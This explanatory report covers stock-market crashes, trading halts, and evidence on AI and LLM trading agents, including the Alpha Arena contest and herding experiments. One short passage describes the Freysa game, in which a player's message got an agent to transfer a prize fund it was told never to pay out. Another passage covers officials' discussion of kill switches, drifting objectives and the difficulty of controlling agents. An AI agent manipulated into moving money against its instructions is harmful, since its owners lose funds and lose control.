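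The regulators and the futures exchange disagreed about how much portfolio insurance had contributed to the crash. The SEC thought it had made selling faster and more concentrated, and had scared off buyers, who could not tell how much more the insurers would sell. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where much of the futures selling took place, accepted that the insurers had contributed significantly but said they were one source of selling among many. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, was the most sceptical. CFTC (1988) argued in its final report that the cascade theory described at most a brief adjustment between share and futures prices, which was a result of the wider fall and not its cause. Its acting chairman told Congress that the timing of trades did not fit the theory. All three had a stake in the answer, since the CME and the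 CFTC had a futures market to defend and the SEC was responsible for the stock exchange.

The 40% figure counts sales in only one of the two markets, and some of those sellers might have sold anyway, so it can't establish whether the programs caused the crash. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash, and many told him that they had reacted to the price falls more than to any particular news. So people without a program were also selling because prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Share prices also collapsed in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance. The programs probably made the fall considerably worse, especially in futures, but the evidence doesn't show that they were enough to cause it.

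### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 the futures market and most share trading were electronic. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report on the flash crash that September. The Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary. All times are New York time.

Share prices had been falling since the morning because of fears about Greek government debt. The worst of the crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, where liquidity was already falling. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) gives figures from the investigation, which Berman worked on at the SEC. Buyers had orders waiting for about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, and only 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. Most traders would not have noticed, because they could see only the orders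 close to the current price, and those hardly changed.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its execution algorithm was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Such a rule is meant to keep a seller from overwhelming the market when trading is light. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target for the next minute is 900. But if other programs start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 30,000, the target rises to 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived. The company's sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, it had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first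 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and seldom hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, a third of the market's volume. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold shares, so share prices fell by about as much.

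Shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, many of them with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Unfilled buy orders were now worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed for cases in which a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price reaches a certain level) would push the E-mini's price more than six index points at once, or about 0.6% at the time. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but cannot trade, and an auction then sets the new price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. The fund's program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the price was rising.

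The worst prices in individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move so staff could check what was happening. The firms told investigators they had worried about faulty data, their own risk limits, and a catastrophe they had not yet heard of. Some offered worse prices or traded less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point, and Berman was struck that nobody would spend $25 million to buy them at that discount. Within a minute they were down 36%, and they then rose by more than a quarter in five minutes.

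Some shares ran out of genuine buyers. Exchanges required market makers to quote a price at all times, and those who did not want to trade met the requirement with absurd quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Customers' orders to sell at any price, including many small investors' stop orders, went through at these quotes. Other shares traded at $100,000 each. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

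That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price was not covered, so that sale stood. The prospect of cancellations had also discouraged buying during the crash. If a firm bought shares at a very low price and sold them a minute later, the exchange might cancel only the purchase, leaving the firm owing shares it no longer had.

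### Who was responsible for the flash crash

The joint report traces the crash to the fund's sale in an already thin market, and emphasises that the selling program ignored the price. The public suspected the high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May, which involved more than 15,000 accounts. They focused on the 16 most active accounts among those that constantly bought and sold but held little. For each second, they compared the change in these traders' holdings with the change in price. The relationship was almost the same during the crash as on the three days before. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, roughly a twentieth of what the fund was selling.

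This finding does not mean that high-frequency traders played no part in the crash. Like other intermediaries, they would not absorb a sale that large, and they routinely sold when they had bought more than they wanted. On 6 May they sold about 2,000 contracts this way as the market collapsed. A firm that had tested such a program on the trading of 3 to 5 May would probably have found nothing wrong with it. Berman concluded that the same type of firm in the stock market did not seem to have caused the wave of selling but did join it as prices fell. These accounts overlap more than they conflict, and the joint report's description of the futures market relied partly on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues.

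Neither account covers Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his house. In a complaint filed in April 2015, the CFTC (2015) accused him of using a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at once, at neighbouring prices. He allegedly placed them to make other traders expect heavy selling, intending to cancel them before anyone could accept them. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal. According to the CFTC, the program ran for over two hours on 6 May and added close to $200 million of selling pressure. The criminal complaint, as quoted on the blog of the brokerage Themis Trading, put Sarao's orders at 20–29% of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini until 1:40 p.m. That is probably Chicago time, which would be 2:40 p.m. in New York, just before the steepest part of the fall.

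In 2016 a court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, which is much weaker than admitting he caused the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the trading millisecond by millisecond and concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, as Fortune (2016) reported.

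The CFTC's own complaint gives the sceptics some support. It lists at least a dozen days on which Sarao's orders affected prices, including 4 and 5 May, but the market crashed only on 6 May. However, large sales like the fund's had also gone through without a crash. Both the fund's sale and Sarao's orders could probably do so much damage only in a market as thin as the one on 6 May, and Sarao's orders may have helped to thin it.

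### Shocks from false news

On 25 August 2000 a fake press release claimed that the chief executive of Emulex, a US maker of computer networking equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. A former employee of a press release service had written it, hoping to profit when the shares fell. News services repeated it, and the price dropped about 60%, from over $100 to $43, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. The shares recovered most of the loss that afternoon. A crash like this can happen without sophisticated programs. People reading headlines probably did most of the selling, although stop orders automatically sold some investors' shares near the bottom.

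On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell almost 1%, a paper loss of about $136 billion, and recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the story. Some trading firms already used software that read news and social media, and the speed of the fall suggests that such programs sold. Some of this software had probably learned from data how to classify text, which would make it an AI system. Regulators do not appear to have published a breakdown of sellers like the one for 6 May 2010, so any estimate of the programs' share of the selling is a guess.

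A false story can also push prices up. On 7 April 2025, with markets falling steeply over new US tariffs, posts on X claimed that a White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The broadcaster CNBC repeated the claim on air and Reuters sent it out as a headline. The S&P 500, down more than 4% earlier that morning, was briefly up more than 3%. The White House called the report false, and the gain disappeared. People at both news organisations had passed the claim on, so the rise cannot be blamed on trading programs alone, and nobody has shown how much of the buying was automatic.

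Two days later, Trump did announce a pause. Share prices jumped, and the rise set off several automatic pauses in trading of stock index futures, according to Databento, a company that sells market data. A firm whose programs wait for confirmation of such news will often miss the move when the news is true.

### Forced selling in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges impose a selling rule on anyone who trades with borrowed money, whereas portfolio insurers chose their own. If a trader puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin, a 10% fall in the price would wipe out the $10,000, so the exchange's software sells the position, or "liquidates" it, slightly before then. That sale can lower the price enough to liquidate another trader who borrowed a little less.

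On 10 October 2025, after US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and some smaller cryptocurrencies lost more than half their value within minutes before rebounding. The data firm CoinGlass counted liquidated positions worth more than $19 billion in 24 hours, held by about 1.6 million traders. If traders had typically put up a tenth of the money themselves, they would have lost about $1.9 billion of their own.

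The exchanges' safeguards made the problem worse. When a liquidated position sold for too little to cover its debt and an exchange's reserve fund could not make up the difference, some exchanges forcibly closed other traders' profitable positions. Some of these traders were professional firms that had bet on a price fall in one place to offset holdings elsewhere. Losing that protection gave them a reason to stop buying. The forced selling was automatic and followed fixed rules. Unlike in the flash crash of 2010, real news started the selling, and bitcoin did not return to its earlier price in the following weeks.

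### Circuit breakers and Limit Up-Limit Down

Limits inside a single firm, such as those Knight and Citigroup lacked, cannot stop a fall that many firms contribute to. The Brady task force therefore recommended price limits and trading halts coordinated across markets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers later in 1988.

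Under current US rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither of these halts applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 2010 flash crash didn't trigger a market-wide halt because the lowest threshold then was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell only about 9%.

A market-wide breaker also doesn't halt trading when a single share plunges while the index is steady. Soon after the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes, but one mistaken trade could trigger the pause. Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced it from 2013, prevents trades outside a moving band. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and it is wider for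 many other shares and at some times of day. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Such a rule would have prevented anyone from selling a $60 share for a cent on 6 May 2010.

The five-second pause that day is the most persuasive example in favor of halts, because the price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require something similar in every market. The exchange had an interest in the success of its own safeguard, and the price might have stopped falling then anyway. But the pause could plausibly have helped, because the market lacked buy orders and the pause gave buyers time to send some while nobody could sell.

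Longer halts have a mixed record. The US market-wide breakers were first used on 27 October 1997, when they stopped trading for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 350 points. The Dow fell another 200 points within about 25 minutes of reopening, and trading ended early for the day. The index recovered more than half of the loss the next day. In March 2020, as Covid spread, the 7% breaker halted trading on four days. Trading remained orderly and the halts gave people time to read the news, but the news was bad, and the S&P 500 still closed 12% down on 16 March.

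On 24 August 2015, trading halts made it harder to price exchange-traded funds. US markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 Limit Up-Limit Down halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares, and dealers keep a fund's price in line with its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the shares in the baskets had not opened or were halted, so dealers could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves if they bought it. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26% at one point, when the index was down by far less. If a fund reopened at a price that was much too low, the band of permitted prices was set around that price, which limited how quickly the fund could recover. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

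China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Once the index was down 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so they had a strong incentive to sell quickly. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second only stops trading for another 15 minutes. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons and continued to fall after the rule was suspended, so the breaker does not explain the whole decline.

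An improvised halt in 1987 had suggested the same benefits and costs. On Tuesday 20 October, the day after the crash, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in stock index futures and options for around an hour. Carlson recounts that shares in New York began to recover while traders were no longer constantly seeing lower futures prices, then fell again when the futures reopened. A pause is most useful when prices fall because traders lack time to think or find buyers. It helps less when investors have good reasons to sell, and it can do harm when it stops one market while a closely linked one stays open.

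### Why 2010 reversed within the hour and 1987 did not

Flash crashes reverse partly by definition, since people use another name for a fast fall that lasts. But the two crashes also differed in ways that explain what followed each one. The Dow regained more than half of its 19 October loss in two days, fell 8% the following Monday, and did not pass its August 1987 peak until 1989.

In 2010 the fall in the last few minutes had little to do with the value of US companies. Once traders had checked that their data was sound, shares at a 20% discount were a bargain. In 1987, however, share prices had been rising faster than profits for years, interest rates were going up, and some commentators had warned that shares were overpriced. A buyer on 19 October could reasonably suspect that the lower prices were right.

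The fund in 2010 had a fixed number of contracts to sell, and it finished six minutes after the pause. In 1987, by contrast, each new fall in prices increased the number of shares that portfolio insurers had to sell under their models. Under the same rule, they would buy again only after prices had risen.

Information also travelled more slowly in 1987. The New York exchange was reporting trades more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through or what the market's real level was. In 2010 most firms could check their systems within minutes.

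New York's market makers bought heavily early on 19 October, but by the end of the day they had lost much of their financial capacity to keep buying. Futures traders had to cover their losses in cash, and the demands for payment were about ten times their usual size. The clearinghouse, which handles these payments, collected from the losers well before it paid the winners. Some brokers sold the holdings of customers who could not pay, which added to the selling. On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and its officials telephoned large banks to encourage them to keep lending to brokers. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a normal $200–400 million. The flash crash ended before anyone needed such help.

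Investors are also more willing to buy if they know how much selling is still to come. The SEC complained that in 1987 they could not judge this, even though portfolio insurers followed known formulas and a regulator could have asked them for the totals. A firm that uses a learned trading system may not be able to say how much the system will sell after a 10% fall, particularly if the training data contained few falls of that size.

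## How much trading AI systems do, and how they fare with real money

The programs that sold during the 1987 and 2010 crashes followed rules that people had written. AI systems could cause a similar crash only if they controlled enough money to move prices and could trade it without a person approving each order. Programs already do most of the trading in large stock markets. It is much less clear how many of them learned their behaviour from data, and few financial firms say they let a language model trade by itself.

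### Where learning enters a trade

Algorithmic trading doesn't require AI. An algorithm that sells 100,000 shares for a fund can follow a fixed rule, like the program in 2010 that was set to target 9% of the market's volume.

A machine learning model trained on past trades might predict where the price will go in the next ten seconds, so that the program sells sooner when the model predicts a fall. A person still decided to sell the 100,000 shares, and the model affects only the timing. At some funds, a model's forecasts also determine what to buy and sell, so its errors can do more damage.

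An LLM agent can read a company's results, decide that the shares are overpriced, choose how many to sell and send the order to a broker. This takes seconds or minutes because the model has to generate text. The fastest trading programs react in millionths of a second, so LLM agents are unlikely to replace high-frequency traders soon. They are more like fund managers or small investors, except that thousands of them could act on the same headline within a minute.

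### Does machine learning do most of the trading?

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, that "algorithmic trading based on machine learning" accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets. Their bulletin is about a simulation of AI investors. They give the figure as background in the opening paragraph, citing a 2025 report on AI in finance by the economist Thierry Foucault and three co-authors.

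The figure probably covers all algorithmic trading. Market researchers estimated that high-frequency firms alone handled about 60% of US share trading in 2009, when trading programs relied much more on fixed rules and simple statistics. The share that uses machine learning would also be very hard to measure. An exchange receives a price and a quantity, which look the same whether a trained model or a fixed rule produced them. Someone would have to ask the trading firms, many of which treat the answer as a trade secret.

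The CNA commentary by the hydrologist who built a trading agent gives a similar estimate for currencies, 70–80% of trading for immediate delivery, but calls this algorithmic trading. It is safest to read the 60–70% figure as a rough measure of how much share trading is automated. If so, it is an upper limit on the part that uses machine learning, and it doesn't show how much trading LLM agents do.

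### What financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, provides better evidence on agents. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

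The table gives the percentages Business Quarter reported for AI agents and the approximate number of firms each represents if all 105 answered the question. The rows overlap because a firm can have several agents with different powers.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
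| Act with "conditional autonomy" | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

Most of this activity is not trading. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and customer communications, but reluctant to let them execute trades, start payments or approve decisions about customers. Fewer than 10% expected agents to do these things, even counting planned deployments.

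These percentages are shares of firms, not of money, so one large bank with a trading agent could matter more than dozens of small brokers. The ten firms with the most AI accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered highly important. The firms also reported on themselves, and they do not represent the whole UK financial sector.

Some of the largest US firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This seems to conflict with Bridgewater's launch in 2024 of a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions. Presumably people at Bridgewater still have to approve the models' proposals or set the rules for acting on them. A firm can truthfully say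 that humans are in charge even if they almost always accept a model's recommendation.

Surveys elsewhere give very different figures. Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30% of the firms it surveyed in July and August 2026 used AI agents and another 25% were running trials, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The uses included "some trading-related activities", which could range from drafting a market summary to placing orders. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which about 21% of firms had moved beyond trials. The surveys covered different kinds of firm and may well have counted different things as agents, so the fourfold gap between the UK and global figures probably doesn't mean that UK firms are four times as advanced.

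Firms that keep people in charge of trading can still depend on the same AI suppliers. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly important AI systems, and the three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the model-supplier relationships that firms reported. Lewis Silkin notes that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they built, but only 24% did so for ones they bought. A faulty update could therefore give analysts at many firms the same wrong risk estimate, though they would have time to question it before trading.

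### How the Bank of England's view has changed

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee devoted its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* to AI. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall named herding and closer links between important markets as possible future risks.

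According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee did not think that generative AI or AI agents posed a systemic risk yet. It expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because financial firms intended to use more advanced AI, and it asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to study agents in payments and financial markets.

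Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave more detail at a conference of central bankers on 30 June (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, which found that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this "could change quickly".

Her first reason for expecting change was that AI was becoming more capable. The software tasks that the latest models could complete had been doubling in length about every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024, and recent progress in finding security flaws suggested that the pace might now be faster still. This is good evidence that agents will be able to do more, but weaker evidence that banks will let them trade, because a bank also has to consider who pays if an agent makes an expensive mistake.

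Breeden was concerned that agents in markets might respond in the same way to the same trigger and so amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. Authorities would then have to observe and contain the combined effect of many firms' agents, as well as check that each firm used its models properly. The Bank was already working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, to simulate agents. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include the public interest, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

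Some accounts made these ideas sound more advanced than they were. The AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor says that the Bank was researching kill switches, but Breeden only raised them as a question to explore and announced no design. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported that she had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation, but she said that more sophisticated governance "may be needed". Her reasons were that the existing rules were not written for autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Her most immediate worry was AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, not trading.

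A kill switch for all the AI agents in a market would be much harder to build than one for a single firm. Its operator would have to identify which orders came from agents, even when an agent makes the decision and conventional software sends the order. Stopping the agents would also stop any that were buying, and in 2010 the worst share prices came after many firms' programs had withdrawn from the market. Stock markets already have halts that apply to every trader, which avoid both problems.

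Hall returned to the subject in a speech published on 11 November 2026. According to Legal 500, he described a "new age of delegation" but argued that its central risk was an old one. An investor who hires a fund manager, for example, already has to worry that the manager will take large risks to earn a bonus. His warnings about collusion and vanishing liquidity went further than he had gone with MPs a year earlier, but he did not call for new regulation. He wanted firms to make AI agents comply with the current rules and to make clear who is accountable for the agents.

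The comparison with fund managers is limited because a manager may behave well for fear of losing her job or going to prison, and neither threat works on software. Regulators can still fine the firm, which gives it a reason to restrict its agents. This supports Hall's view for regulated firms, but fines do little to restrain people who run agents from home.

In its latest assessment, published on 26 November, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, Business Quarter reported. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Bank of England had hardly changed its assessment of how widely finance uses agents since the spring, but it had become more worried about how they behave. It said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them.

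### Small investors and their agents

Small investors can let an AI agent trade their money without approval from a risk committee. Robinhood, a US broker popular with these investors, offers "agentic accounts" for this, and there were more than 150,000 of them by September 2026, according to an academic preprint. This count doesn't measure how much money the accounts hold or how many of the agents are active.

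About 80% of UK 18- to 40-year-olds who are fairly new to investing have turned to AI for help with it, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), but asking a chatbot about shares is very different from letting it trade. The FCA also commissioned research in which a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million UK adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set, though many of them may never do so.

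Bots are already common on prediction markets. According to the CNA commentary, 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, are reportedly bots, and an analytics firm attributes over 30% of Polymarket's wallets to AI agents. These figures are second-hand and are weak evidence of AI's trading skill. A list of the most profitable accounts leaves out every bot that lost money, and a bot can make money by following a fixed rule. For example, if a bet on "yes" costs 48 cents and a bet on "no" costs 49, buying both costs 97 cents and pays out a dollar whatever happens.

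The commentary's main argument is that regulators are watching the wrong people, because they survey banks while thousands of individuals build agents on the same few models and report to nobody. The adoption figures do leave these individuals out. But the author exaggerates when he says that people like him face no circuit breakers. An agent that trades US shares must go through a broker, which has to check its orders against preset limits, and the exchange's trading halts also apply to it. His point is stronger for prediction markets and cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers can often connect their own software directly.

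He also claims that a bot with $10,000 and one with $10 million contribute in the same way to the risk of agents moving together. That can't be true of their effect on prices, because the larger bot can sell a thousand times as much.

### Alpha Arena and other live results

In October 2025 Nof1, a company that researches AI trading, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade with. The contest, called Alpha Arena, used contracts that follow the prices of six cryptocurrencies, and the models could take positions much larger than their deposits. Every few minutes, software sent each model recent prices, recent trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. The model replied with what to buy or sell, how much, and when to give up on the trade. The software then placed the order without human approval.

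The contest ended on 3 November, after just over two weeks.

| Model | Developer | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba | about $12,200 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | about $10,500 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | about $6,900 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about $5,500 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | about $4,300 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | about $3,700 | −63% |

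Together the models lost about $17,000 of their $60,000, or 28%. The ranking means very little, because luck has a large effect over such a short time. If bitcoin typically moves 2.5% in a day, a model holding a position five times the size of its account will typically gain or lose about 12% of the account a day. If the daily moves are independent, a model with no skill will typically be up or down by around 50% after 17 days. Qwen's gain and two of the four losses are within that range, and the other two losses are not far outside it.

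Frequent trading probably explains part of the losses. Gemini made more than 200 trades, while Qwen made around 40. If an exchange charges 0.05% on each purchase and sale, buying and then selling a $50,000 position costs $50 in fees. Doing that a hundred times would cost $5,000, half of a $10,000 account, even if the model's predictions were no worse than chance.

Several models also made a more basic error in Nof1's early trials. They read prices as running from oldest to newest, even though the instructions explained that they were listed from newest to oldest. A model that makes this mistake treats a rising price as a falling one. Each order it sends may still have a sensible size and price, so a broker's checks would let it through.

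Later in 2025 Nof1 ran a second contest, in which eight models traded contracts based on US shares under four sets of rules. Only one, a new version of Grok, made money overall, with an average return of about 12%. That contest was also short, and all the models in the first one are now more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models trade. But they show that an agent can lose most of its money within weeks even when no one attacks it and no software fails.

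Agents can also lose money without making a bad trade. In November 2024 the creators of an online game gave an AI agent called Freysa control of a prize fund and instructed it never to pay out. Players paid to send it messages, and the 482nd message got it to transfer about $47,000. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, and made it transfer about $106,000. People caused both losses deliberately, so they were not accidents, but the agents could transfer the money and nothing blocked the transfers.

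### Whether agents could move a whole market

All of these losses were too small to disturb a market. Small investors' agents are far from causing a crash. If each of 150,000 accounts held $5,000, an invented figure, and every agent sold everything on the same day, they would sell $750 million of shares. By comparison, the fund whose sale preceded the flash crash of 2010 sold $4.1 billion of futures in about 20 minutes, and hundreds of billions of dollars of US shares now change hands every day.

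The agents could do more damage if they all sold the shares of one small company, or if their sales triggered selling by other programs. In the feedback model used earlier for the 1987 and 2010 crashes, programs that sell another $0.9 billion for every 1% fall turn $750 million of sales into $7.5 billion. The agents would start such a crash, but fixed-rule programs could do most of the selling. A few large funds could increase the amount of money agents manage much faster than small investors could. One fund that let an agent manage $5 billion would add more than all 150,000 accounts in this example combined.

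In the speech, Breeden described a market-wide disruption caused by LLM agents as something that could happen. Neither the speech nor the summary of the Bank's November report attributes any actual disruption to them. The Bank attributed the autumn's volatility to the conflict in the Middle East, worries about government debt and changing expectations of AI companies' profits, and said that hedge funds cutting back their borrowing had helped push up interest rates on French government bonds.

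If an AI agent did play a role in a crash, officials might not recognise it. Investigators took months to reconstruct the flash crash from records of individual accounts, and such records show who sold but not whether a person or a model made the decision. Better information may come from the FCA. According to Legal 500, it plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses.

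## Whether AI traders act alike

However many AI agents trade in a market, they can crash it only if most of them sell at the same time, either because they copy one another or because they react to the same news in the same way. Researchers have tested both possibilities with LLMs, and have also tested simpler programs that learn by trial and error. All of this evidence comes from laboratory games and simulated markets.

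### Shared models and shared errors

Suppose 100 funds each have a 1% chance each day of selling everything they own by mistake. If their errors are independent, one fund a day makes this mistake on average, and the chance that ten or more make it on the same day is less than one in ten million. Now suppose all 100 use the same model, which fails for all of them at once. The average is still one fund a day, but every fund sells on one day in a hundred, on average.

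One worry is model monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same few AI models. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that the financial system can usually absorb one firm's trouble because other firms don't share it, but a single fault in AI infrastructure that many firms depend on affects them all. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives their own views. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because how much the risk matters depends on how similar the errors of different AI systems are.

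Some evidence suggests that AI traders are quite similar. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents and found that 12 reported using a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The code for several of these designs now supports newer models, but people who copy a design may well keep its default model. Models from different companies also make correlated errors. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. A correlation of about 0.68 between any two forecasters' errors would produce that result, and at that correlation even a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

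However, users can give the same model different instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market and told LLM agents to act as value investors, momentum traders (who buy what has been rising) or market makers. The agents mostly kept to these roles, so agents using the same model could be on both sides of a trade. Because agents tend to follow their instructions, there is also a risk that they will trade alike if thousands of people give them similar ones.

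### Do LLMs follow the crowd?

People sometimes buy a share mainly because others are buying it, which can inflate a bubble. LLMs might do this less because they don't fear missing out, or just as much because they were trained on human writing. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this by repeating an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four LLMs from 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

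In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time. The traders act in turn and can see the earlier trades. A computer first sets the price at 50, then adjusts it after each trade.

In one version, everyone knows that the traders have real information. If the first trader buys, the price rises to 70, and if the second also buys, it rises to about 84. A third trader should then value the asset at about 93 and buy if her signal is good, or value it at 70 and sell if her signal is bad. Traders never gain by copying others in this version, because the price already reflects the information revealed by earlier trades.

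In the other version, the computer sets the price as if there were only a 15% chance that any trader has real information. It therefore raises the price only a little after each purchase, to about 58 after two. A trader who has received a signal knows that there is real information, so she can infer more from the two purchases than the price reflects. Even if her own signal is bad, she should value the asset at about 69, so her best choice is to ignore the signal and follow the crowd by buying.

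The table shows how often the professionals and the LLMs behaved in each way.

| Behaviour | Professionals, information certain | LLMs, information certain | Professionals, information uncertain | LLMs, information uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal and did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Bought, or sold, whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
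| Did not trade, whatever the signal | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Traded against both signals | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The LLMs relied on their own signals more than the professionals did and never followed the crowd. In the 9% of decisions where they ignored their signals, they always traded against the crowd. This was partly because, in nearly two-thirds of cases, they mistakenly valued the asset in their written reasoning at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one, whatever the earlier traders had done. An agent that reasons this way will sell at a price of 84 even with a good signal. In the version with uncertain information, following the crowd would have been the better choice in 37% of the LLMs' decisions.

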